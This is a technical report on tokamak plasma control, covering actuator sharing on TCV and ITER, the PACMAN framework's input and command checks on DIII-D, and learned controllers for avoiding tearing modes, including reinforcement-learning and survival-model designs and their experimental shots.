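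In shot 58821, Vu and colleagues controlled pressure and tearing modes without also controlling the safety factor. The manager used one launcher to stabilise a 2/1 mode and left the other for pressure control. Because the launchers shared a power supply, the tearing-mode controller set the power of both, and the pressure controller could only aim its own. The pressure could not reach its target while the mode was present. After the mode disappeared, the manager gave both launchers to the pressure task, and the pressure followed its target well except when the target was so low that the launchers reached their minimum power. A later increase in the target triggered another mode. Good allocation could not prevent this, because reaching the pressure target made the plasma less stable.

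In shot 62441, the actuator manager had wrong information about the neutral beam. An operator had set the beam to start at 0.8 seconds, but the manager treated it as available earlier and assigned it to pressure control. The controller's integral term accumulated error for 0.1 seconds while the beam was off, so the pressure overshot its target when the beam fired. A gyrotron also tripped in this shot, but no task was using it by then.

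Vu and colleagues tested the loss of an actuator in use by simulating a trip of one of ITER's two neutral beams. The beam had been helping to control the safety factor, so the manager replaced it with the second beam, which had been serving the pressure task, and gave the pressure task two radio-frequency antennas. This met all the requests, because the safety-factor task needed a source that drives current and the pressure task needed only heat. The simulation contained no plasma model, and the team set the task activations by hand, so it tested the allocation logic but did not show whether the plasma would remain stable.

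### What a smaller allocation does to a learned policy

A learned policy could lose actuators without any fault in its own hardware, as the pressure task did in the ITER simulation. The controllers in these TCV experiments were conventional, so the effects on a neural policy are inferred.

Suppose a policy was trained with 1 megawatt always available and now has only 0.5. It commands 0.8 megawatts, receives 0.5, and the pressure stays below the target. The simulator may never have produced low pressure together with high commanded power. A policy that acts only on the latest measurements might keep commanding more power than it can get. A policy that also receives the accumulated error, like the network of Tracey and colleagues, could respond less predictably as that input grew beyond its training range. It might also overshoot when the power returned, as the conventional controller did in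 shot 62441.

If a single policy commanded both heating and shape, the actuator manager might limit the heating but allow the shape change meant to accompany it. A coil policy that loses one coil has the same difficulty.

The PCS can also deliver more power than the policy commands. In shot 62441, a separate task added heating to keep the plasma in H-mode, so the pressure could not fall to its low target. Training should therefore include cases where the delivered power is above the policy's command, as well as cases where it is below.

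Giving the policy its current limits is easy in the TCV scheme, because every controller already receives its assigned range. Maljaars and Felici call such controllers resource-aware. But the extra input helps a neural network only if the limits vary during training. If the input is always 1 megawatt in the simulator, the network can't learn what 0.5 megawatts means, and its response to that value could be arbitrary.

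**Training with random actuator loss** supplies those examples. The simulator should remove power mid-run as well as at the start, because a sudden loss leaves the plasma and the controller in a different state from a planned low-power shot. Without the actuator limits as an input, the policy would have to infer a loss from the plasma's response, which takes time, and it could mistake the loss for a drop in confinement. It might also learn to act cautiously all the time and perform worse when all the actuators work. Training with both the losses and the limits avoids this, but depends on the simulator modelling the plasma well at reduced power.

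How the manager describes the limits also affects how much the policy has to learn. ITER's 24 gyrotrons have almost 17 million on-off combinations. If the manager instead gave ranges, as in the TCV scheme, the policy would need only the total power, position and type available. Two allocations with the same ranges can still behave differently, for example if one contains a slower actuator, so training should also vary the delays.

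Without any retraining, the supervisor could run the policy only while its power allocation stays within the tested range, and otherwise switch to a classical controller. But the classical controller would receive the same 0.5 megawatts, so if the pressure target needs 0.8 megawatts, the supervisor also has to lower the target or free more power. Frequent switching could disturb the plasma. In shot 58821, the pressure task's allocation changed twice after the task started, the second time just as a new tearing mode appeared.

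Combining these remedies is probably the most practical choice. Engineers could train the policy on the reductions they expect in normal operation, with the limits as an input, and switch to a classical controller for larger losses. The actuator manager should enforce the hardware limits in both cases.

Paruchuri's *Dynamic Actuator Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* proposes using reinforcement learning for the allocation itself. A learned allocator would have the same problem with actuator losses it was not trained on, but a poor decision could affect every task that shares the actuators.

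## Checking a learned controller's inputs and commands on DIII-D

PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) is a software framework that runs neural networks and other learned models inside DIII-D's plasma control system (PCS). A team from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) described it in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, a November 2025 preprint published in *Nuclear Fusion* in July 2026. According to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), the work builds on TCV's scheme for sharing actuators among conventional controllers.

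Most groups had built each learned controller as a separate demonstration. Andy Rothstein, one of PACMAN's developers, says in SciTechDaily's report that creating the framework and installing its first model took months, but the second model took a couple of days. He says the team can install a model one week and a retrained version the next. This pace leaves little time to study each version, so it helps that PACMAN's checks on inputs and commands stay in place when the network changes.

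### From measurements to a heating request

In each control cycle, data moves forward through four blocks. Suppose a network sets the beam power using the plasma's temperature profile.

1. **Input block:** PACMAN reads the latest profile and checks it for errors. Diagnostics deliver data at rates from 100 hertz to 1 megahertz, so lower-level programs store the data on their own processors. PACMAN keeps only its previous cycle, typically the last 10 or 20 milliseconds, to show how the plasma is changing.
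2. **Model block:** the software scales the profile to the range the network expects and reads the error flags. If the data is valid, the network runs and its output goes to the next block.
3. **Controller block:** a controller turns the network's output into an actuator request, such as 8 megawatts of beam power. It may be a PID loop or a simple threshold. If the network has already chosen the power, the controller may only have to convert the format.
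4. **Output block:** PACMAN compares the requests from all its controllers, applies final limits and sends the result to the rest of the PCS.

PACMAN belongs to Level 3, the highest of the three levels of control algorithm on DIII-D. It sends its 8-megawatt request to a Level 2 algorithm, which can accept or reject it based on configured limits. If the Level 2 algorithm accepts, it works out when each beam should switch on and off, and Level 1 algorithms produce the hardware commands. The developers compare this to a control room, where a physics operator may tell an experimentalist that a requested plasma is not achievable. However, DIII-D does not enforce the hierarchy, and some of its algorithms span two levels. Engineers therefore need to confirm for each actuator that a separate algorithm checks the request.

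### The checks and what they miss

The table lists the checks in the order a signal reaches them. Real-time EFIT is the code that reconstructs the plasma's shape, and the 3D coils add small magnetic fields that vary around the ring.

| Check | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Real-time EFIT does not converge | Models that need its results usually do not run |
| Impossible data | For example, a temperature that is not above zero | Models that need the data usually do not run |
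| Stale data | The latest timestamp is too old | Models that need the data usually do not run |
| Faulty controller input | A measurement or model output that the controller needs has an error | The controller computes no command |
| Command conflict | Two controllers send conflicting commands to an actuator | PACMAN sends no command and informs the operators |
| Final clamp | A beam power, microwave power, gas-valve voltage, mirror angle or 3D coil current is outside its range | PACMAN holds the command at the minimum or maximum |
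| Level 2 limit | For example, the total beam power exceeds a configured limit | The Level 2 algorithm can reject the request |

Operators can also use the input checks to see which signals need attention before the next shot. Like other range checks, they miss values that are wrong but plausible, such as a recent profile that shows a core temperature of 3,000 electronvolts when the actual temperature is 2,000.

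Some inputs also come from another neural network, RTCAKENN, which estimates plasma profiles from a combination of diagnostics and supplies them to several PACMAN models. Its output could be recent and physically possible but still wrong, and the developers' list of checks does not include comparing it with an independent estimate.

Numerical errors need separate protection. For some models, the team limits the inputs and internal calculations to prevent overflow, where a number becomes too large for the computer to represent. In single-precision arithmetic, for example, $e^x$ overflows when $x$ exceeds about 88. Later steps can turn the result into NaN ("not a number"). PACMAN runs many of its networks as C code, where a comparison such as "greater than the maximum" is always false for NaN, so a clamp that only tests whether a command is too high or too low would let NaN through.

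The final clamps, as the developers describe them, set only minimums and maximums. The developers' claim that the clamps guarantee no bad actuator command will be executed is therefore too strong. If the allowed beam power is 2 to 10 megawatts, a clamp stops a request for 15 megawatts but allows 10 megawatts even when the plasma is already close to a pressure limit. It would also allow a jump from 2 to 10 megawatts in one cycle. One PACMAN controller, which uses the beams to control waves driven by fast particles, also limits how quickly the power can change.

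PACMAN's clamps duplicate many lower-level limits. This protects against a missing or incorrect limit in one place, but the settings have to agree. If PACMAN allows 10 megawatts and the Level 2 algorithm allows only 9, a request for 9.5 megawatts passes the clamp, and the Level 2 algorithm may reject it. A clamp at 9 megawatts would have delivered almost all the requested power. All these checks run inside the PCS, so they do not replace hardware trips.

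### Conflicting commands

The conflict rule prevents PACMAN from choosing arbitrarily between controllers. If one controller requests 6 megawatts from the beams and another requests 4, PACMAN sends neither request. The TCV actuator manager avoids such conflicts by assigning each actuator to at most one task before the controllers compute their commands.

Because of the weakness in PACMAN's rule, a faulty controller could block a healthy one without ever sending a command outside the limits. For example, it could keep requesting 4 megawatts when the healthy controller correctly requested 6. The healthy controller would not receive information about the conflict in the same cycle, because data moves only forward through the blocks. It might detect in the next cycle that the power had not changed, but if it had an integral term, it could keep accumulating error until then.

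The developers call their present approach naive. They suggest that one controller could set a base power and another could add a small correction, so that the requests add up instead of conflicting. SciTechDaily reports that PACMAN "resolves" conflicting instructions, which could be a loose description of the preprint's rule or reflect a change in the journal version.

### Heating control in shot 204975

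In DIII-D shot 204975, neural networks trained with reinforcement learning (RL) had full control of the neutral-beam and microwave power, within fixed safety limits. Their first goal was to make the plasma's normalised beta follow a target. Normalised beta adjusts beta for the plasma's size, magnetic field and current:

$$\beta_N = \beta\,\frac{a B_T}{I_p}$$

Here $\beta$ is in per cent, the minor radius $a$ in metres, the toroidal field $B_T$ in teslas and the plasma current $I_p$ in millions of amperes. Higher values give more plasma pressure for the same field and current, but also bring the plasma closer to pressure-driven instabilities.

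The second goal was to create internal transport barriers, regions inside the plasma where heat escapes more slowly. These barriers depend on magnetic shear, which describes how the safety factor $q$ changes between the plasma's centre and edge. Wakatsuki, Suzuki and colleagues, in *Investigation of q-profile and normalized beta control in JT-60SA using reinforcement learning*, explain that weak or negative shear in the inner half of the plasma can reduce heat transport and produce a barrier. PACMAN calculated the shear for the networks as

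$$s = 2\,\frac{\psi_N}{q}\,\frac{dq}{d\psi_N}$$

where $\psi_N$ is a measure of position that runs from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge. The shear is negative where $q$ falls towards the edge.

The team trained the networks in RAPTOR, a fast simulator of plasma profiles. During the shot, an observer network used the temperature profile, safety-factor profile and current actuator settings to estimate the strength and width of the barrier. It then selected one of three other networks to set the beam power aimed near the centre, the beam power aimed away from the centre, and the microwave power. DIII-D's beam algorithm cannot accept the two beam powers directly, so PACMAN's controller block converted them into power requests for individual beams.

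PACMAN treated all four networks as one model. Its error checks operate between blocks, so they would not automatically check whether the observer had selected the right network. A wrong selection could produce valid heating requests that were unsuitable for the plasma, and the clamps would pass them.

PACMAN met the controller's required 50-millisecond cycle, of which the networks took 0.8 milliseconds. The preprint includes recordings of the plasma and the heating commands from the shot, but leaves the detailed results to a separate manuscript. It shows that a learned controller could set DIII-D's heating through PACMAN, but does not report how accurately the plasma followed its targets or how much the checks contributed.

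### When doing nothing is safe

If an input is faulty, PACMAN's controllers send no command. The developers chose this rule to protect the machine, but acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that a future version could start a designated ramp-down instead.

The effect of sending nothing also depends on the lower-level algorithms. If PACMAN requested 8 megawatts from the beams and then sent nothing, a Level 2 algorithm might keep the power at 8 megawatts, return to a preprogrammed 5, or switch the beams off. The PACMAN paper does not specify which. *Parallelized Real-time Physics Codes for Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Erickson and colleagues, 2025), written by several of the same developers, argues that PCS software for a reactor must define its behaviour in every edge case. By that standard, PACMAN's rule is incomplete until each actuator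 has a defined response to receiving no command. The examples below assume that the actuator keeps its last setting.

**Pressure control with one stale profile.** Suppose the pressure is on target during a steady flat-top when confinement improves slightly, so the present heating power is 5 per cent more than the plasma needs. At the same moment, the temperature profile becomes stale and the controller misses a 50-millisecond cycle. In a simple model, the plasma's stored energy rises above its target by

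$$\frac{\Delta W}{W} = \frac{\Delta P}{P}\left(1-e^{-t/\tau_E}\right)$$

where $W$ is the target energy, $P$ the power needed to maintain it, and $\tau_E$ the time the plasma takes to lose its heat. If $\tau_E$ is 100 milliseconds, the energy is 2 per cent too high when the controller resumes. Even if the fault continued, the energy would level off at 5 per cent above the target. Holding the power is safe if the plasma can tolerate that increase, and it is gentler than switching the beams off.

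In one PACMAN experiment, a learned model predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds in advance, according to Nuclear News. The PCS can use the warning to aim microwaves where the mode would form, but the mirrors that steer them move slowly. *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a mirror speed of about 5 degrees per 100 milliseconds. In that time, the heated region moves by about 0.075 on a scale from 0 at the plasma's centre to 1 at its edge.

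If the heated region has to move by 0.12, the mirror needs 160 milliseconds, which leaves only 40 milliseconds to spare. If a stale profile then stops the controller for three 20-millisecond cycles just after the warning, the microwaves reach the target 20 milliseconds after the mode was due to appear. The microwaves also need time to affect the plasma, so the real margin is less than 40 milliseconds. Keeping the mirror still is therefore unsafe here, even though the mirror is working normally.

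A fault can remove the information PACMAN needs to tell these situations apart. If the stale profile is also an input to the tearing-mode predictor, the predictor cannot detect that the risk is rising. The PCS could instead use the last valid prediction. If the predicted risk was low, the PCS could hold the heating briefly. If it was high, the PCS could continue moving the mirror to its last valid target or start a ramp-down.

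Starting a ramp-down after every fault would end too many shots. A 5-second flat-top contains 250 cycles of 20 milliseconds. If an input failed in one cycle in 1,000 and the failures were independent, 22 per cent of shots would end early. A persistence rule would prevent most of these shutdowns, if its delay left enough time to respond.

A controller can also keep running with less hardware after some faults. Farre-Kaga and colleagues developed ECHO, an algorithm that recalculates the power and mirror angle of every gyrotron in each cycle, taking hardware failures into account. If six equally powerful gyrotrons were each on for 80 per cent of the time and one failed, the other five could restore the total power by staying on for 96 per cent, though the mirrors might also have to move to restore the heating profile. The team reports that ECHO worked reliably on DIII-D despite gyrotron failures.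 It still needs valid plasma profiles, so it does not solve the problem of missing measurements.

Missing measurements are likely to be more common in a power plant. Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, expects neutron damage to degrade both diagnostics and actuators. If a controller needed ten independent signals, each valid 99 per cent of the time, and stopped whenever one failed, it would be inactive for about 10 per cent of the shot. A power plant would need controllers that can work with some signals missing, and a safe response when too many are missing.

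Engineers can test some of these responses without waiting for a real fault. PACMAN's predictor of bursts from the plasma's edge has a test input that replaces the network's prediction with a signal the user chooses, so the team can check how the downstream controller responds. In a similar test, the team could stop PACMAN's commands and see what each lower-level algorithm does.

### Time limits and vertical control

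A controller can also fail by taking too long. Rothstein and colleagues explain that the algorithms in each DIII-D PCS process run one after another within a fixed cycle. If they do not finish within the cycle, the behaviour is undefined and errors can spread to other algorithms. In one test, a code that calculates the path of the microwaves normally took about 20 milliseconds but once took nearly 40.

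The RL networks in shot 204975 ran in 0.8 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle, so doubling their runtime would still leave most of the cycle free. PACMAN's controller for plasma profiles takes about 15 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond cycle, so doubling its runtime would exceed the limit by about 10 milliseconds. The developers' list of checks does not include one that stops a slow model. They plan to run models in parallel, which would shorten the cycle. However, the parallel-processing library that Rothstein and colleagues built for DIII-D makes the main program wait for every calculation to finish, so one slow calculation can still delay the rest.

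PACMAN's developers exclude control of vertical displacement events (VDEs) because these can develop in less than a millisecond, faster than PACMAN can send commands. PACMAN used a 2-millisecond cycle for its edge-burst predictor. In that time, a 1-millimetre displacement would grow to 1.6 centimetres at the highest growth rate in the TCV examples, before counting delays in the sensors and power supplies.

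PACMAN would make vertical control even harder if it skipped a cycle because of a faulty input. During one skipped 20-millisecond cycle, the same displacement would grow to about 40 centimetres even at the lowest TCV growth rate, so the plasma would hit the wall before moving that far. DIII-D's fast vertical loop therefore has to keep working when PACMAN sends nothing.

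## Avoiding tearing modes on DIII-D with learned control

PACMAN is too slow for vertical control, but changes in a DIII-D plasma's profiles can reveal a coming tearing mode hundreds of milliseconds ahead. Benjamin, Rea and colleagues (2025) point out in *A review of machine learning-driven studies of tearing modes* that fusion output and the severity of these modes both generally increase with plasma pressure. A controller therefore has to keep the pressure high without triggering a mode. Researchers at Princeton and their partners have tested two ways of doing this with neural networks. In one, the network set the heating power and the plasma's shape. In the other, the network only estimated the risk of a mode, and a fixed rule determined where to aim the microwaves.

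### A network that chooses beam power and shape

Seo and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning (RL) controller in DIII-D's version of the ITER baseline scenario. The safety factor (q) near the plasma's edge was about 3, and the beams applied at most 1 newton-metre of torque, so they did little to keep the plasma rotating. When q at the edge is low, the q = 2 surface, where the 2/1 tearing mode forms, lies close to the wall. The mode locks easily when the plasma rotates slowly.

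The team first trained a network on recorded DIII-D data, which they labelled as stable or tearing using magnetic signals. The network uses the plasma profiles and actuator settings to predict normalised beta and the likelihood of a tearing mode 25 milliseconds ahead. This likelihood, which the team calls tearability, runs from 0 to 1.

This dynamics model then served as the training environment for a second network, the policy. The policy receives five profiles at 33 points each, or 165 numbers: electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, safety factor and pressure. It outputs the total beam power and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half. In each training step, the software picked recorded profiles at random, the policy chose an action, and the dynamics model predicted the result. The reward was

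$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_N$ is the predicted normalised beta, $T$ the predicted tearability and $k$ a threshold that the team set before training. With $k = 0.5$ and a normalised beta of 2.3, a tearability of 0.49 earns 2.3, while 0.51 earns −0.01. This sharp drop teaches the policy to put the tearability limit ahead of the pressure.

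During a shot, the existing PCS algorithms carried out the policy's requests and held the edge safety factor and torque at their planned values. The team compared policies trained with three thresholds against two conventionally controlled shots.

| Shot | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ target 2.3 | Large tearing mode at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
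| 193277 | RL, $k = 0.2$ | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | RL, $k = 0.5$ | No disruptive instability before the planned end of flat-top |
| 193281 | RL, $k = 0.7$ | No disruptive instability before the planned end of flat-top, but tearability stayed near 0.7 after 3.5 s |
| 193282 | RL, with 1.8 MW of constant microwave heating | Loss of plasma-current control at 3.1 s, later disruption |

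Normalised beta, integrated over the shot, was also higher in shot 193280 than in the stable conventional shot, so the policy did not avoid the tearing mode simply by keeping the pressure low throughout.

In shot 193277, the cautious policy kept tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds, often by asking for less beam power. When the instability developed, the policy tried to cut the power further, but the power had already reached a floor that the team had set outside the network to keep the plasma in H-mode. The training had not included this floor. Seo and colleagues attribute the failure to the floor's interference with the policy, and they later found that the dynamics model could have forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption.

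Removing the floor might not have saved the plasma. The plasma could have dropped out of H-mode, and Seo and colleagues note that lowering the pressure can itself cause tearing under some conditions. It would be better to include the floor in training, so that the policy learns to use triangularity or act earlier when it cannot reduce the power.

According to the team, the loss of current control in shot 193282 was unrelated to the policy. Tearability briefly rose above the threshold and then fell, which they take as evidence that the controller is robust. However, the edge safety factor had also risen from 3 to 4, and a higher value generally makes tearing less likely, so the loss of current control may have caused some of the recovery.

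The three thresholds show that the method still needs some tuning, although *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (US Department of Energy, 2025) credits it with eliminating manual tuning. Someone has to choose $k$, and because $k$ is part of the reward, each new value requires another round of training.

### A network that only estimates the risk

One proposal for ITER is to aim microwaves at the q = 2 surface continuously. The current they drive replaces the pressure-driven current that a magnetic island would remove. Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues explain in *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* that this works on present machines but uses more power than necessary. Their controller aims the microwaves at the q = 2 surface only when a network predicts a high risk of a mode. The rest of the time, the gyrotrons drive current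 off-axis, which helps sustain a high-performance scenario.

*Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, an October 2025 conference contribution by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, presents this as a controller that shares actuators between two goals. The PACMAN paper, *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describes a survival-model predictor with a threshold for each gyrotron. The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same controller, because they agree on the plasma scenario, the two tasks and the switching rule.

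When the predicted probability of a tearing mode rises above 10 per cent, one gyrotron turns to the q = 2 surface. A second turns above 20 per cent, and so on. A low-pass filter smooths the probability so that one bad data point does not move a mirror. Other PCS algorithms then calculate the mirror angle and steer the beam.

*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein et al., 2025) explains how the predictor, a survival model, works. Survival models come from medicine, where they estimate how long patients with given symptoms and treatments will live. Here the plasma's profiles and heating correspond to the symptoms, and a tearing mode corresponds to death. The team trained the network on 6,050 DIII-D shots, 1,476 of which contained tearing modes. They counted a mode when the relevant magnetic fluctuations stayed above 12 gauss for 50 milliseconds. They left those fluctuations out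 of the network's inputs because it might otherwise rely on the same signal used to label the modes.

The network outputs the probability of a mode within a period that the user chooses, so operators have to set the period and the thresholds together. If the risk is constant and there is a 10 per cent chance of a mode in the next 500 milliseconds, the chance over a second is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19 per cent. Doubling the period would therefore bring the second gyrotron close to turning, even though the plasma had not changed.

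The rule could also make the gyrotrons switch back and forth. If current drive at the q = 2 surface lowers the risk below 10 per cent, the gyrotrons return to their other task, and the risk may rise again. The low-pass filter removes noise but would not stop this slower cycle. Separate thresholds for aiming the gyrotrons at the surface and for aiming them away would help, like the hysteresis in TCV's event monitor.

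### Warning times and outcomes in the gyrotron experiment

At a threshold of 20 per cent, most of the predictor's correct warnings came more than 500 milliseconds before the mode. Rothstein repeated the 500-millisecond figure in May 2026. Nuclear News gave the warning time as about 200 milliseconds, which matches the time that Farre-Kaga and colleagues give in the primary paper for re-aiming the microwaves and affecting the plasma. A 500-millisecond warning would leave time for the driven current to take effect after the 160-millisecond mirror movement in the earlier PACMAN example.

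The experiment consisted of 11 shots, from 199597 to 199607.

| Shots | Conditions | Prediction and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 199597 | Reference, without active steering | Mode predicted at 2.3 s, appeared at 2.7 s |
| 199598, 199599 | Early shots after the reference | Correctly predicted as unstable |
| 199600, 199601 | Extra microwave power | Correctly predicted as stable |
| 199602, 199603 | Lower plasma current | Predictor failed, and modes appeared |
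| 199605 to 199607 | Unstable conditions, with active steering | Modes predicted, none reported |

Farre-Kaga and colleagues report a success rate of 82 per cent, or 9 of 11 shots. They do not discuss shot 199604 individually, but the total implies that they counted it as a success. The rate measures prediction, not how often the controller prevented a mode. It includes the three steered shots, where nobody can check the prediction because the controller changed the plasma afterwards. Without them, the predictor was right in 6 of 8 shots.

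Shot 199606 is the clearest comparison with the uncontrolled reference shot. It used the same settings, except that the microwaves moved to the q = 2 surface whenever the network predicted a tearing mode. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report that steering the microwaves kept normalised beta higher than in the reference shot.

Later analysis complicates the claim that the steered plasmas were free of tearing. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) applies a different learned model to fluctuations in the plasma's microwave emission. In shot 199607, the model flags renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds, after microwaves from the gyrotrons had suppressed the mode. This activity may have been too weak to meet the 12-gauss definition, so both results could be correct. Knowing where the gyrotrons were pointing at 3.4 seconds would help show whether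 the microwave suppression failed or was ended too soon.

### What operators can inspect, tune and override

An operator can follow the gyrotron controller's whole decision. For example, one gyrotron turned because the probability was 14 per cent and the threshold was 10 per cent. The RL policy outputs only a beam power and a triangularity. Seo and colleagues calculated their published tearability curves after the shots. Operators could run the dynamics model alongside the policy to see the risk in real time, but its estimate would not necessarily explain the policy's choice.

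A rule of thumb would not always help operators judge the policy's choice, because tearability can fall as pressure rises, so more beam power is sometimes the right response to a high risk. Seo and colleagues argue that in such cases a simple controller that switches beam power up and down, like the one Fu and colleagues described in 2020, could oscillate or make the plasma less stable. The RL policy can handle these cases because it learned from the dynamics model's predictions, but an operator who sees the power rise during a warning has no quick way to tell whether the policy is right.

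The gyrotron controller uses a probability from a network that people cannot interpret directly. Farre-Kaga and colleagues used Shapley analysis, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among its inputs. In their experiment, a hot plasma core raised the predicted risk most, and core rotation generally lowered it. For the reference shot, the analysis estimates that electron temperature raised the predicted probability by 0.15 and rotation lowered it by 0.1. The team ran the analysis after the experiment on a second network that used only profiles, because inputs such as heating power and normalised beta obscured the profiles' effect. The results therefore apply to a network closely related to the predictor that ran on DIII-D, rather than to that predictor itself.

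Tuning is also easier when the rule is separate from the network. Operators can change a gyrotron's threshold without retraining, and the effect is easy to predict. To make the RL policy more cautious, they need another policy trained with a lower $k$. The choice of $k$ matters because the plasma disrupted in a tearing instability only under the most cautious of the three policies.

Operators can override the gyrotron rule by keeping one or more gyrotrons on a fixed task. The remaining gyrotrons still follow their own thresholds but have less total power to suppress a mode. Limiting the RL policy's beam power has less predictable effects because the policy chooses power and shape together. Shot 193277 is an example in which the policy had been trained without the limit.

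Two other designs leave more of the decision to conventional software. *Avoiding m/n=2/1 neoclassical tearing modes via machine learning-based gas flow controller* describes a controller, so far developed offline, that uses the difference in rotation frequency between the q = 1 and q = 2 surfaces. In the DIII-D plasmas it covers, 2/1 modes typically appear when this difference falls below 0.8 kilohertz. A PID loop adjusts the gas flow to keep the difference above that value, so operators can compare a physical quantity with a known limit.

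The other design is ECHO, which aims the gyrotrons to match a target heating profile. Its network predicts where each beam will deposit heat, with an average error of 0.027 on a scale from 0 at the plasma's centre to 1 at its edge. Farre-Kaga and colleagues could check ECHO's results after the experiment with temperature measurements and a full ray-tracing code, but no established physics code can check tearability in a comparable way. ECHO still needs an operator or another algorithm to decide when the target should move to the q = 2 surface.

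### When the prediction is wrong

A false alarm in the gyrotron controller reduces off-axis current drive somewhat. If only the 10 per cent threshold is crossed, the controller diverts one gyrotron from its normal task and the others continue. A false alarm in the RL policy can reduce the heating of the whole plasma, as the cautious policy did before it reached the power floor.

A missed mode is more serious for both controllers. The gyrotron controller leaves the microwaves where they were, so the outcome is about the same as it would have been without the predictor. The RL policy may make the outcome worse. If the dynamics model underestimates the risk in some region, training has rewarded the policy for raising the pressure there, and it will add power as the plasma approaches the mode.

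Tests that use the same dynamics model can also miss its errors. When Seo and colleagues gave the policy 1,000 random samples from past experiments, it reduced tearability in 98.6 per cent of the unstable cases and raised normalised beta in 90.7 per cent of the stable ones. The dynamics model calculated these responses, so the test shows that the policy learned its task but not where the model misrepresents the plasma.

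A 10 per cent error in measured electron density changed the estimated tearability in shot 193280 by about 20 per cent on average. If that is a relative change, an estimate of 0.48 could correspond to anything from 0.38 to 0.58, on either side of the 0.5 threshold. The trend over time remained similar, which suggests that the estimate is more reliable for showing whether the risk is rising than for showing exactly when it crosses a threshold.

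In the two shots that the survival model got wrong, the lower plasma current led to a different instability, which triggered the tearing mode. This instability barely changed the profiles, and the network did not receive magnetic fluctuation signals, which could have revealed it. Farre-Kaga and colleagues suggest adding such signals. Until then, a conventional detector for the other instability could steer the gyrotrons without waiting for the network.

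After a mode locks, there is usually some time before the plasma disrupts, most commonly about 270 milliseconds on DIII-D according to *Statistical analysis of m/n = 2/1 locked and quasi-stationary modes*. A mirror could move the heated region by about 0.2 of the distance from centre to edge in that time, but the microwaves would have to act on a mode that is already large. The PCS should therefore keep a separate locked-mode response, whatever the predicted probability is.

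### Whether the controllers prevented the modes

A plasma that stayed stable under a learned controller might have stayed stable without it. The reference shots make this less likely, because similar plasmas did develop tearing modes in them. The evidence would be stronger if the teams had repeated the reference shots more often and alternated them with controlled shots.

In the RL session, the comparison shots were run before the controlled ones. Every earlier shot except the low-pressure reference disrupted, while only two disrupted once RL control was in use. Changes in the machine during the session, such as in the condition of the wall, could have contributed to the difference. The grouping also favours the controller, because Seo and colleagues counted shots where a mode appeared before the policy took over among the earlier ones.

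They also argue that each shot provides more evidence than usual because it contains many control cycles. Those cycles do show more about how the policy responds to changing profiles, but each shot still gives only one outcome for judging whether the policy prevents disruptions.

The gyrotron experiment had just as few shots. If the first three shots were repeats of the same unstable conditions and all developed modes, the true rate of modes in such shots could still be as low as 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, three stable shots would occur by chance one time in four.

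The timing in shot 199606 raises further doubt about how much the microwave-driven current helped. At 3.14 seconds, the microwaves had not yet driven much current at the q = 2 surface, and the predicted risk was high. The reference plasma had developed its tearing mode at 2.7 seconds. Unless an earlier period of steering had helped, the plasma outlasted the reference by more than 0.4 seconds without much current there. By 3.92 seconds the current had built up and the risk had begun to fall, but the Shapley analysis attributes part of this fall to a lower density. The microwaves may also have lowered the density, though Farre-Kaga and colleagues acknowledge other possible causes.

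Experiments in which the electron cyclotron beams were turned off give better evidence that the beams prevent tearing modes. *Gyrokinetic simulations of the influence of electron cyclotron current drive* (2018) describes earlier DIII-D operation in which a high-pressure plasma remained stable until the current drive stopped, and the expected 2/1 mode then appeared. Similarly, in one TCV shot, a mode appeared only after the team turned off the preventive beam. These results make it plausible that the steered gyrotrons prevented modes, but they do not show that the network's predictions were needed.

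Testing the predictions requires other comparison shots. One set could aim the same gyrotrons at the q = 2 surface continuously, to show whether steering on demand prevents as many modes and how much power it frees for other tasks. Another could aim them there at preset times, for the same total duration as in a controlled shot. If those plasmas were equally stable, the timing of the predictions would have added little. For the RL controller, the team could replay the beam power and triangularity from shot 193280 as a fixed programme. If the replayed shots developed modes more often, that would be evidence that the policy helped by responding to the plasma, and not only by finding a good set of waveforms.

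## Passing control to a neural network and taking it back

While the DIII-D heating networks ran, a classical controller kept control of the plasma's position. A network that commands the coils must instead take over both the plasma and the existing coil currents from another controller. If its first commands differ sharply from the last classical ones, they can disturb the plasma. The same problem arises when the classical controller takes the coils back, and in an emergency the plasma may already be moving towards the wall.

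### Starting without a jump in command

Engineers call a transfer bumpless if the command does not jump when the controllers switch. In a PID loop, they achieve this by choosing the starting value of the integral term. If $u_{old}$ is the outgoing controller's last command and $e$ is the error at that moment, the integral term should start at

$$I_0 = u_{old} - K_p\,e - K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Suppose the outgoing controller commands 60 volts, and the incoming loop's proportional and derivative terms are 20 and −5 volts. The integral term should start at 45 volts. If it started at zero, the command would drop from 60 volts to 15 in one cycle.

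A loop waiting in the background can also develop windup, the build-up of error in the integral term that made the pressure overshoot in TCV shot 62441. With the gains Xing and colleagues used to simulate a PID loop for EXL-50U, a steady 2-millimetre error adds 0.8 volts to the integral term every millisecond. If a network held the plasma 2 millimetres off target for 200 milliseconds, the waiting loop's integral term would grow by 160 volts, close to the 190-volt limit in the simulation. Recalculating $I_0$ from the actual coil voltage in every cycle prevents this and keeps the loop ready to take over.

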